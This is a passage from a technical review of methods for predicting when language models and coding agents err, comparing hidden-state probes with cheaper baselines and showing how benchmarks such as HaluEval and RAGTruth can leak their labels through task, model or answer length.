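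Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested whether hidden states improve on this. They ran three open coding models on 200 Bash tasks, 1,014 SQL tasks and 971 Python tasks, with at most ten turns per task. Automatic tests decided whether each run had succeeded, so no judge model was needed.

Their first method computes 28 features from how hidden states move between the task, the model's reasoning, its actions and the feedback. The second, an action-state probe, averages the last-layer hidden states at the ends of the actions, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. The probe ignores the final "submit" command because it might otherwise learn from the command's form instead of the work before it. The table gives AUROCs, with Zhang and colleagues' method as the external baseline.

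| Model | Task | Runs that succeeded | External baseline | Displacement features | Action-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | Bash | 33.5% | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B | SQL | 71.3% | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B | Python | 51.0% | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B | Bash | 30.3% | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B | SQL | 67.4% | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B | Python | 47.3% | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
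| DeepSeek 6.7B | Bash | 22.5% | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | SQL | 50.0% | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | Python | 35.6% | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

One of the two internal methods had the highest AUROC in each of the nine settings, from 0.704 to 0.842. But that involves picking the better method for each setting after seeing the results, and a team has to choose one in advance. On this evidence, the action-state probe is the better choice, because it scored below the external baseline only on DeepSeek's Bash runs, while the displacement features did so in four settings.

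The Bash results are the least certain. DeepSeek succeeded on only about 45 of the 200 tasks, so an AUROC near 0.70 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, and the differences between methods for DeepSeek could easily be due to chance. The probe's lead is more convincing on the SQL and Python sets, which are about five times as large.

The same DeepSeek runs show why calibration alone is not enough. A score based on average token probability had an expected calibration error of 0.006, which is nearly perfect, but an AUROC of 0.482, which is no better than guessing. A predictor can get this result by giving every run a probability close to the overall success rate.

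Mammen and colleagues estimate that the probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds and suggest using it to stop an agent before a command runs. But the AUROCs in the table come from averages over complete runs. Performance after two or three actions could be considerably worse.

### Early warnings are less reliable

Trivedi and colleagues measured how much worse a predictor performs when it scores a solution early. In their system, a small model writes the solution while the predictor scores its risk. When the risk score crosses a threshold, a stronger model writes a short passage and the small model continues from there. The table gives the predictor's AUROC after 16 tokens, after 128 tokens and at the end.

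| Problems | Small model | 16 tokens | 128 tokens | Full trace | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 26% |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 52% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 0.5B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 52% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 58% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 1B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 86% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 0.5B | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 76% |

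For Qwen 1.5B on GSM8K, most of the improvement in AUROC comes by 128 tokens. On the harder problems in MATH-500, the predictor is still little better than chance at that point. A team that knew only the final AUROCs, 0.86 on GSM8K and 0.78 on MATH-500, would greatly overestimate the early warning it could get on MATH-500. Part of the late improvement may also come from trace length, one of the 85 features. Length helps little at 128 tokens because all the traces still running are equally long.

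Waiting is a disadvantage because later changes have less effect. When the researchers altered one or eight tokens at various positions, changes near the beginning were the most likely to alter the rest of the solution. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that mistakes tend to start early. They also found that entropy rises sharply where the reasoning first goes wrong, which seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.53 for single-token entropy. Both results can hold if entropy also rises sharply at many harmless points, because a sharp rise would then be poor evidence of a mistake even though it typically accompanies one.

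The harm from a late warning depends on what the system can still do about it. With Llama 1B on GSM8K, inserting short passages from GPT-4o mini during the solution raised accuracy from 47.8% to 88.8%. Asking GPT-4o mini to revise flagged solutions after they were finished gave at most 59.8%. But having it answer the flagged questions from scratch gave 87.8% and used slightly fewer GPT-4o mini tokens than intervening early. If the system can start again, the main loss from a late warning is time. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent a message may not be able to start again.

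Extra computation can also provide an earlier warning. Zhao's method looks ahead by completing the solution from each step. The first two changes in entropy alone gave an accuracy gap of 16.7 points, compared with 21.9 for the whole curve, and required about 60% of the computation.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A score can correctly predict that a run will fail because it reflects how hard the task is or how badly this attempt is going. Recognising hard tasks helps a system decide which ones to give to a person or a stronger model. Choosing between several attempts at the same task, or deciding whether to restart one, requires a score that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

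Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated the two abilities. The study trained the agent itself to state its confidence, instead of adding a separate predictor. With each action, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B wrote a number from 0 to 100 for its chance of eventually completing the task. Training rewarded completing the task and also rewarded accurate confidence at every step, using

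reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent maximises this reward on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, stating 0.2 earns an average of 0.84, while stating 0.5 earns 0.75.

Hathidara first trained on recorded runs. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across three environments: the household tasks of ALFWorld, the text games of TextWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. However, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86. It beat the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld, but not in WebShop.

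Step number is such a strong predictor because failed runs tend to last longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failed run, regardless of the agent's stated confidence. To remove this effect, Hathidara trained agents by running them live in ALFWorld and looked at the first three steps separately. The study also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of difficulty. The table gives AUROCs before training and the range across four versions of the reward.

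| Comparison in ALFWorld | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742–0.799 |
| Step number alone, all steps | 0.817 | 0.827–0.845 |
| Confidence, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Step number alone, first three steps | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average confidence per task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Confidence within the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

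Over all steps, the number of steps taken predicts failure better than the trained agent's stated confidence. In the first three steps, the step count is useless, but the agent's confidence is informative and training improves it. The improvement comes from recognising hard tasks. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task before and after training, none of the four versions showed a detectable gain, though each comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks and could have missed a modest gain.

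The training procedure helps explain this. The agent attempts each task six times, and on a hard task all six attempts may fail. Training then has no good attempts to contrast with the bad ones, so it lowers the agent's confidence at every step of that task, including the first.

Expected calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, but much of that drop came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Early steps give better evidence of progress. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

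In TextWorld, the trained agent got better at telling attempts apart early in a run. Its within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, but there was no gain over the whole run. Hathidara could not establish that the confidence reward caused the early gain. A control agent, trained only to write its confidence in the correct format, had a within-task AUROC of 0.517 over the first three steps, compared with 0.506 for the fully trained agent.

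The other studies, by Sun et al. and Mammen et al., generated one run per task without random sampling, so their AUROCs could come largely from recognising hard tasks rather than failed runs. Teams that want to use a score to choose between attempts need to test it on several attempts at each task, including successes and failures.

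## Building a test set that does not give the labels away

The right-or-wrong labels in a test set contain mistakes, and a predictor can learn these mistakes if they follow a pattern. Right and wrong answers may also differ in ways unrelated to correctness, such as length, the kind of task or the model that wrote them. In either case, a high AUROC on the test set is weak evidence that the predictor will find wrong answers once deployed.

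### How answers get their labels

The simplest method is exact match, which compares the answer with a reference answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects "Jefferson" if the reference is "Thomas Jefferson".

Word overlap is more lenient. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that series has m words, the answer has a words and the reference has r words, then

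overlap = 2m / (a + r)

Researchers often count an answer as right if the overlap is at least 0.3. Here are five invented answers to the question about the third president, with "Thomas Jefferson" as the reference.

| Answer | Words | Truth | Overlap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | 2 | right | 1.00 | right |
| It was Thomas Jefferson | 4 | right | 0.67 | right |
| Thomas Paine | 2 | wrong | 0.50 | right |
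| James Monroe, who served two terms | 6 | wrong | 0.00 | wrong |
| The third president of the United States, serving from 1801 to 1809, was Thomas Jefferson | 15 | right | 0.24 | wrong |

Suppose a predictor uses the number of words as its risk score. Its AUROC is 1 against the overlap labels, because both answers labelled wrong are longer than all three labelled right. Its AUROC against the answers' actual correctness is 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

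The same thing happens with real detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared overlap labels with labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged each answer against the reference. For Mistral 7B's answers to a set of Google search questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with overlap labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, the two values were nearly equal (0.709 and 0.700), so the distortion depends on how a model phrases its answers. The paper also tested the effect of repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information. After four repetitions, the AUROC with overlap labels had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

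Three people also labelled 200 of the Mistral answers. They agreed with 40% of the "wrong" labels from word overlap and 74% of the judge's. The researchers chose many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both methods should make fewer labelling errors on ordinary answers.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested seven labelling methods against human labels on 450 answers. Labels from model judges agreed best with the human labels. Risk scores based on length alone were competitive when most of the overlap methods supplied the labels, but came last when the model judges did. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model is both the judge and part of the predictor, the two may share errors, which would inflate the AUROC.

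Judge models also make systematic errors. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to mark unsupported statements in new answers by three models. Its main error was marking supported statements as unsupported, mostly in answers that resembled lists. A predictor trained on such labels could learn to flag answers because they resemble lists.

Human labels are also noisy. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators judged whether sentences had support in a source text. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and accuracy was 89% when two agreed. If such errors are unrelated to the risk score, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5, as Santilli and colleagues prove. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let a be the share of "wrong" labels that are correct and b the share of "right" labels that are correct. Then

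measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

A predictor with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.72 if 77% of the labels in each class were correct, and 0.81 if 89% were. Random label errors therefore make every predictor look worse, but errors that follow a pattern can make a poor predictor look good.

A program can check code and database queries by running them, as in the agent study by Mammen and colleagues, which avoids judging them by their wording. But tests cover only some cases, so faulty code can pass, and a test that expects a particular output format can reject a correct solution.

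### Supplied answers and generated answers

Many test sets use supplied answers, some of them deliberately false, because nobody then has to check which are true. The false ones are often easy to spot. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Azaria and Mitchell's sentences: "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." A language model would be very unlikely to write that itself.

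In use, the predictor reads hidden states from text that the model has just generated, most of which it assigned a fairly high probability. When the text is supplied to the model instead, the predictor may respond to surprising words or an unfamiliar style, which may be absent when the model makes its own mistakes.

Servedio and colleagues closely reproduced the 83% accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probe on Llama 2 7B. When they replaced the false sentences with ones to which the model gave about as much probability as the true ones, accuracy fell to 77%. Finally, they had the model answer trivia questions ten times each, used GPT-4o mini to label the answers, and trained and tested the same kind of probe on them. Accuracy at the best layer was 59%.

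Part of that last drop comes from how the questions were selected. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, so the probe could not improve its predictions by detecting which questions were hard. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of using generated answers.

### Twenty-two methods on six datasets

A large 2026 comparison suggests that supplied answers have inflated many published results. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six datasets, but it tested only Llama 3.3 70B with every method on every dataset. It tested the other 11 models with four methods on two datasets.

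The paper includes a control that compares texts without using anything from inside the language model. A detector's score is treated as suspect if it is less than 0.05 above the control's. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the control and two supervised probes. One probe is a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at a single layer, and the other uses differences between layers.

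| Dataset | Text control | Single-layer probe | Layer-difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 |

HaluEval is the clearest case of a test set that gives its labels away. Two of the 22 methods had an AUROC of 1.00 on it, but the text control had 0.98, so their scores hardly depend on access to hidden states. When the model generated its own answers to the HaluEval questions, the layer-difference probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

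On HaluBench, both probes beat the text control by about 0.14. This is the best evidence in the comparison that hidden states contain something the control misses. The probes averaged 0.88 across all 12 models on this benchmark, compared with 0.56 for the sampling method SelfCheckGPT.

The paper concludes that every method has an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its own results include two methods outside that range. One, which measures how much hidden states vary, has an AUROC of 0.78, and the other has 0.39. The results for the layer-difference probe on MedHallu are also inconsistent, with an AUROC of 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in the check of high scores.

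The single-layer probe's 0.54 on HaluEval is also strange. If the wording gives the labels away almost perfectly, a probe on hidden states computed from that wording should do well too. The paper interprets the low score as a failure of the method to detect errors, but it could also mean that the probe did not read the answer's tokens or that the fit went wrong. The evidence that results on HaluEval are inflated is convincing, but another team needs to confirm the near-chance scores.

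### The conflict over RAGTruth

RAGTruth tests whether a model's answers are supported by the documents it was given. According to *LUMINA* (2025), six models answered each prompt, giving 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers. Human annotators then marked the unsupported passages. The tasks are answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data ("data-to-text"). An answer usually counts as wrong if it contains any marked passage, so a true statement can make an answer wrong if it isn't in the documents.

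*Grounding Probes* reports AUROCs from 0.879 to 0.894 on this dataset, where the large comparison found almost no signal. The highest comes from a probe on Qwen2.5 14B, which reads the documents, the question and the finished answer.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distrust high scores on RAGTruth, since they can partly reflect which task an answer comes from. In the test set, 82% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text answers were wrong, compared with about 34% in each of the other two tasks. A rule that calls every data-to-text answer wrong and every other answer right therefore has an AUROC of 0.712 without examining any answer. A linear probe on the last token's hidden state identified data-to-text prompts perfectly, probably because they contain data in JSON, a distinctive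 format.

The researchers then measured several detectors within each task, including ReDeEP and SAPLMA. ReDeEP compares how much the model draws on the documents with how much it draws on its stored knowledge. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's network.

| Method | All tasks | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text rule | 0.712 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 |
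| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 |

Every detector looks much better on the mixed test set than within any single task. Each task has only 150 test answers, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent. The detectors were also close to guessing on a different dataset.

Mixing answers from several models has the same effect. Suppose one model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and another gets 50 of 100 wrong. A score that gives all of the first model's answers one value and all of the second model's answers a higher value has an AUROC of 0.5 within each model's answers, but 0.74 when they are pooled. In RAGTruth's test set, the share of wrong answers ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B.

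*Grounding Probes* reports how much this matters for its own results. Its best system averages the probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a detector that reads only text. This combination has an AUROC of 0.924 on the pooled test set, but an average of 0.896 when each of the six models is scored separately. The probe alone has an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled set, 0.857 averaged over the models, and 0.859 averaged over the three tasks.

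Pooling can reverse a comparison. *LUMINA* reports 0.857 for a method tested on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 separately. The probe's pooled score of 0.894 is higher than that, but its average on those two models is lower, at 0.818.

Neither average removes both shortcuts, because error rates still vary widely between models on the same task and also differ between tasks for the same model. On RAGTruth's questions, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports error rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B.

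Dubanowska and colleagues list error rates by task for two GPT and three Llama 2 models, which is enough to estimate how well the shortcuts predict errors. A rule that used only the model's name would have an AUROC of about 0.76 on questions, and a rule that used both the task and the model's name would have about 0.84 on all tasks pooled. This doesn't show that the probe in *Grounding Probes* uses these shortcuts, but its pooled AUROC of 0.894 is much less impressive when compared with 0.84 instead of the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

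Some evidence suggests that the probe does not depend much on these shortcuts. When *Grounding Probes* refitted the probe without one of the six models, its AUROC on that model's answers changed by no more than about 0.02 to 0.03, so the probe does not rely on having seen a particular model's style. It could still rely on a style that several weaker models share. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.664, but it explains little of the probe's performance, because comparing only answers of similar length lowers the probe's AUROC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

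### Explaining the gap

The results of *Grounding Probes* and of Dubanowska and colleagues differ less than the papers' titles suggest. On the 450 test answers by Llama 2 7B, the probe in *Grounding Probes* has an AUROC of 0.842, and the logistic regression of Dubanowska and colleagues has 0.795. Part of this gap may come from how the regression's AUROC was computed. On questions and summaries, it equals the regression's reported recall to four decimal places. This happens when someone computes the AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores, which usually lowers it.

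The large comparison is the outlier, and its set-up differs from that of *Grounding Probes* in several ways:

- **Training data.** It trained its RAGTruth probes on at most 400 answers, compared with 15,090, and found the results unstable even with all 400.
- **Control of the fit.** It used a default penalty on hidden states with thousands of numbers. In *Grounding Probes*, the default penalty alone gave AUROCs from 0.786 to 0.851. Compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers first gave 0.879 to 0.894, and so did choosing a stronger penalty, with slightly better results.
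- **Tokens.** Its single-layer probe used the last token, while *Grounding Probes* averaged over the answer. In a test with 5,000 training answers, averaging gave 0.733 to 0.803 and the second-last token 0.632 to 0.703.
- **Reading model.** It used Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 4-bit numbers. *Grounding Probes* used smaller models in 16-bit precision. Size is unlikely to matter much, since models of 3 and 14 billion parameters differed by only 0.015.

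The first three differences could plausibly lower an AUROC from 0.89 to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7. They don't easily account for 0.46.

Another possibility is that the probes did not read the answers at all. The large comparison attributes the weak results to the hidden states having no answer text to reflect. This would fit the AUROC of only 0.52 that *Grounding Probes* reports for the last token before the answer. A separate problem is that RAGTruth's labels describe answers by six older models, so they would be useless for new answers by Llama 3.3 70B.

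The task shortcut makes both near-chance results harder to explain. The prompt reveals the task, and a rule using only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on RAGTruth's full test set. A probe that read only the prompt should therefore do much better than 0.46 or 0.52, unless its sample came mostly from one task or the fit failed.

*Grounding Probes* also doesn't show how well its probe would perform with both shortcuts removed, because it doesn't report AUROCs for each task within each model's answers. The closest available estimate is Dubanowska and colleagues' 0.64 to 0.69 for Llama 2 7B, which comes from a different probe with less training data. Running both kinds of probe on the same answers, separately for each task and model, would resolve most of the conflict.

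### A procedure for building the test set

1. **Define "wrong" before collecting answers.** The definition should cover refusals, partly correct answers and true statements that the documents don't support. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as wrong, for example, so a predictor could gain there by recognising phrases such as "I don't know".

2. **Generate the answers as in use.** Take questions from the intended users where possible, and run the same model with the same prompt and sampling settings. Store the hidden states at the numerical precision that the live system will use. When the authors of *Grounding Probes* accidentally used different precisions for training and testing, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

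3. **Draw several answers to each question.** *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that detectors can score well using the question alone, and that this does not carry over to other subjects. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes that advantage. Keep the questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong as well, because users will ask those too.

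4. **Label by the most direct check available.** Run tests where the output is code. Elsewhere, use a judge model with a reference answer, and have at least two people label a random sample without seeing the risk scores or the judge's labels. Then check whether the judge's errors are more common in long answers, in lists or at high risk scores. Correcting a pattern of that kind matters more than removing a few random errors.

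5. **Look for missed errors as well as false ones.** *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a revision of RAGTruth's labels that changed 1,546 cases. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked no error. Many of the additions were small, such as wrong totals or guesses stated as facts. The revised labels can be wrong too, so people should settle the disagreements.

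6. **Split by question.** Put all the answers to a question, and all the questions about the same document, into the same part. Suppose a dataset has six answers per question and a team randomly assigns 80% of the answers to training. More than 99.9% of the test answers will then have at least one answer to the same question in the training set, and the probe can score well by remembering which questions are hard. Use separate parts for fitting the probe, for choosing the layer and threshold, and for the final test.

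7. **Report every group separately.** Give the number of answers, the base rate and the AUROC for each combination of task and model, and compare the pooled AUROC with that of a rule that uses only the group's base rate. Each group needs enough wrong answers. GPT-4 had only 42 among its 450 test answers in RAGTruth, and the 95% interval for the combined system in *Grounding Probes* ran from 0.807 to 0.930.

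8. **Use the final test set as rarely as possible.** The authors of *Grounding Probes* scored about 944 configurations on theirs. They estimate that choosing the best combination of reading model and weighting on the test set added only 0.002 to the AUROC. With 2,700 test answers the harm was small, but with a few hundred it could be much larger.

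## Comparing the predictor with cheaper signals

A well-built test set can show that a probe detects wrong answers, but not that the hidden states were necessary. Answer length, question difficulty or the model's own token probabilities might rank the answers just as well with less computation.

Papers on probes often go further and claim that a language model knows more than it shows. That claim needs five premises:

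1. A probe on the model's hidden states ranks its wrong answers above its right ones.
2. A classifier that reads only the visible question and answer can't do this as well.
3. The probe does more than recognise hard questions.
4. The model's output probabilities don't contain the same information.
5. The probe reads the information from the model, instead of learning it from the labelled examples.

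Most results in the earlier sections concern the first premise. An operator can set aside whether a model "knows" anything, but should still test premises 2 to 4 before paying for access to hidden states.

### Visible text and length

Response length is the simplest baseline, and it can be hard to beat. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which examined models that describe chest X-rays, a logistic regression on response length alone predicted unsupported content with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence and two facts about the query raised the AUROC only to 0.858. Of the longest fifth of responses, 97.3% had unsupported content. A longer response has more chances to contain an error, so length is a legitimate reason to flag it. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 on these responses may have learned little beyond length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers were also longer and more variable in length,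 even when a judge model supplied the labels.

Comparing answers of similar length is a good way to check whether a predictor is relying on length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four equal groups by length, and its detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. Among the longest tenth of outputs it was 0.865, but that group had only 31 outputs. Length therefore explains little of this detector's performance, though other features of the text could still explain it.

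A text-only baseline covers those other features. It should use the same labels and the same training and test questions as the probe. Such a baseline can be very strong, as in the earlier HaluEval example, where a text control had an AUROC of 0.98. Even labels computed from hidden states may be predictable from text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted such labels, and found that classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

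*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* measures how much a hidden-state probe adds to a combination of signals that take little compute. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each of five kinds of information: the answer's identity, its length and format, its wording, its token probabilities together with agreement among samples, and the prompt. They combined the five scores in another regression, then added the probe's score and measured the gain in AUROC.

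The comparison used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall catalogue identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other was multiple choice.

| Task | Model | Probe alone | Cheap signals | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
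| Identifiers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe performs much better on identifiers than on multiple-choice questions, but on identifiers it adds almost nothing to the simpler signals. Those signals had an unusual advantage there because the same identifiers could appear in both training and test answers. A text classifier could memorise which ones don't exist, and for Qwen the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The multiple-choice gains are probably a better guide to what a probe adds on new material.

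The apparent gain from hidden states also depends on how complete the baseline is. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and the gain was 0.060 when the baseline included only the chosen option, compared with 0.039 when it also included the explanation. Leaving out token probabilities and sample agreement also increased the gain, but it made the final predictor worse.

### Question difficulty

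Much of what a probe predicts can be predicted before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states recorded after the question and before the first answer token. Across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia predicted success on other knowledge questions better than the models' stated confidence did. Such probes are useful for routing questions, but the result doesn't resolve Kadavath and colleagues' doubt about whether a predictor measures how hard a question is in general or what the particular model knows.

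In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the question's category, a simple measure of difficulty included in the baseline, explained most of the variation in correctness. Hidden states raised accuracy in predicting correct answers by 2.4 percentage points over the strongest baseline, which was within the noise of the experiment. They added more for distinguishing refusals from made-up answers. The paper's explanation is that refusing is a decision made inside the model, so the hidden states must encode it, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world.

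Another control replaces the model's hidden states with those of a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of one model, such as Llama, as it read a question, to predict whether another model, such as Qwen, would answer that question correctly. On the full test sets, these probes predicted about as well as probes trained on the model's own states for two of three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. The models tended to fail on the same questions. Any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

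The researchers then tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes on a model's own hidden states now did about 5% better on facts, but still no better on mathematics. This is decent evidence that hidden states contain something specific to the model's factual knowledge. The size of the advantage is less certain, because selecting these questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If that probe partly detects whether Llama will succeed, that signal is misleading on every selected question.

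### The within-question test

The most direct way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare only answers to the same question, as Hathidara did with attempts at the same task. For each question with both right and wrong answers, the test measures the share of right-wrong pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher risk score. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) averages this share over questions to get a within-problem AUROC. It also subtracts each question's average hidden state before fitting.

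Suppose a hard question has three wrong answers and one right one, and an easy question has one wrong answer and three right ones. A score that assigns 0.8 to every answer to the hard question and 0.2 to every answer to the easy one has a pooled AUROC of 0.75. Its within-question AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all answers to the same question the same value.

Kirin (2026) applied this test after several others in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin had it solve synthetic logic questions and trained a probe on its hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only solutions that had not stated an answer by then. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities, which looks like a large advantage for hidden states.

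Most of the hidden-state predictor's advantage over token probabilities disappeared once the baseline also included question difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, the hidden states scored 0.683, while token probabilities plus six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, scored 0.681. Combining all of these signals scored 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109 for the gain. The baseline was somewhat stronger than a practical one because one of the six facts was which option is correct, which an operator wouldn't know.

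The probe still had some predictive power when comparing answers to the same question. In 73 pairs of answers from questions held out of training, it ranked the right answer as safer 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Token probabilities and question facts reached 52%, but a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. The visible text could therefore explain the probe's result, though question difficulty can't, because both answers in each pair are to the same question.

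Further checks suggest that both classifiers may have been detecting solutions that were about to state an answer early. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong solution went on to state its answer earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. The within-question result was 53% on grade-school mathematics and 57% on a related model, and both intervals included the 50% expected by chance.

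### The model's own output probabilities

Output probabilities are a natural alternative to a probe because the network has already computed them. Villuri and colleagues designed the YES-or-NO experiment described earlier so that the form of the answer could reveal nothing. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation or a swap of two parts.

The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, always answered YES, so its wrong answers were exactly the 600 invalid conclusions. Any score that separates valid from invalid conclusions therefore also separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A linear probe did this with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data.

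The network gives each token a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts to a probability. The logit margin is the difference between two of these scores:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = log [P(YES) / P(NO)]

If YES and NO are the only choices, the model answers YES whenever the margin m is above 0. For Qwen3-0.6B, m was above 0 on every item, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so the model always answered YES. But m tended to be smaller for invalid conclusions, and it had an AUROC of 0.887. The margin therefore gave about five-sixths of the probe's improvement over guessing, with no need to train a probe.

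The repair replaces the threshold of 0 with a fitted one, about 2.93 in this case. The system then answers YES only if YES is at least about 19 times as probable as NO. Accuracy rose to 81.0% on logical structures not used to fit the threshold. Using the median margin as the threshold gave the same accuracy without any labels, though it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it moved the average margin almost exactly to 0. The fitted threshold doesn't carry over well to differently worded prompts, so a team has to refit it for each one.

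| Model | Accuracy as answered | Accuracy after repair | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded values. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when answering freely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin also avoids this problem.

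These AUROCs are less informative about the larger models' errors than they appear. Once a model answers NO to many items, separating valid from invalid conclusions no longer amounts to finding its mistakes. The probe gave the correct verdict on 63.4% of the 4B model's 82 mistakes. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, which implies it was wrong on about 30 items that the model got right.

The probe's scores also partly reflected how plausible a conclusion sounded. Its AUROC was 0.962 with the premises and still 0.817 without them. The premises mattered much more for invalid conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, where removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592.

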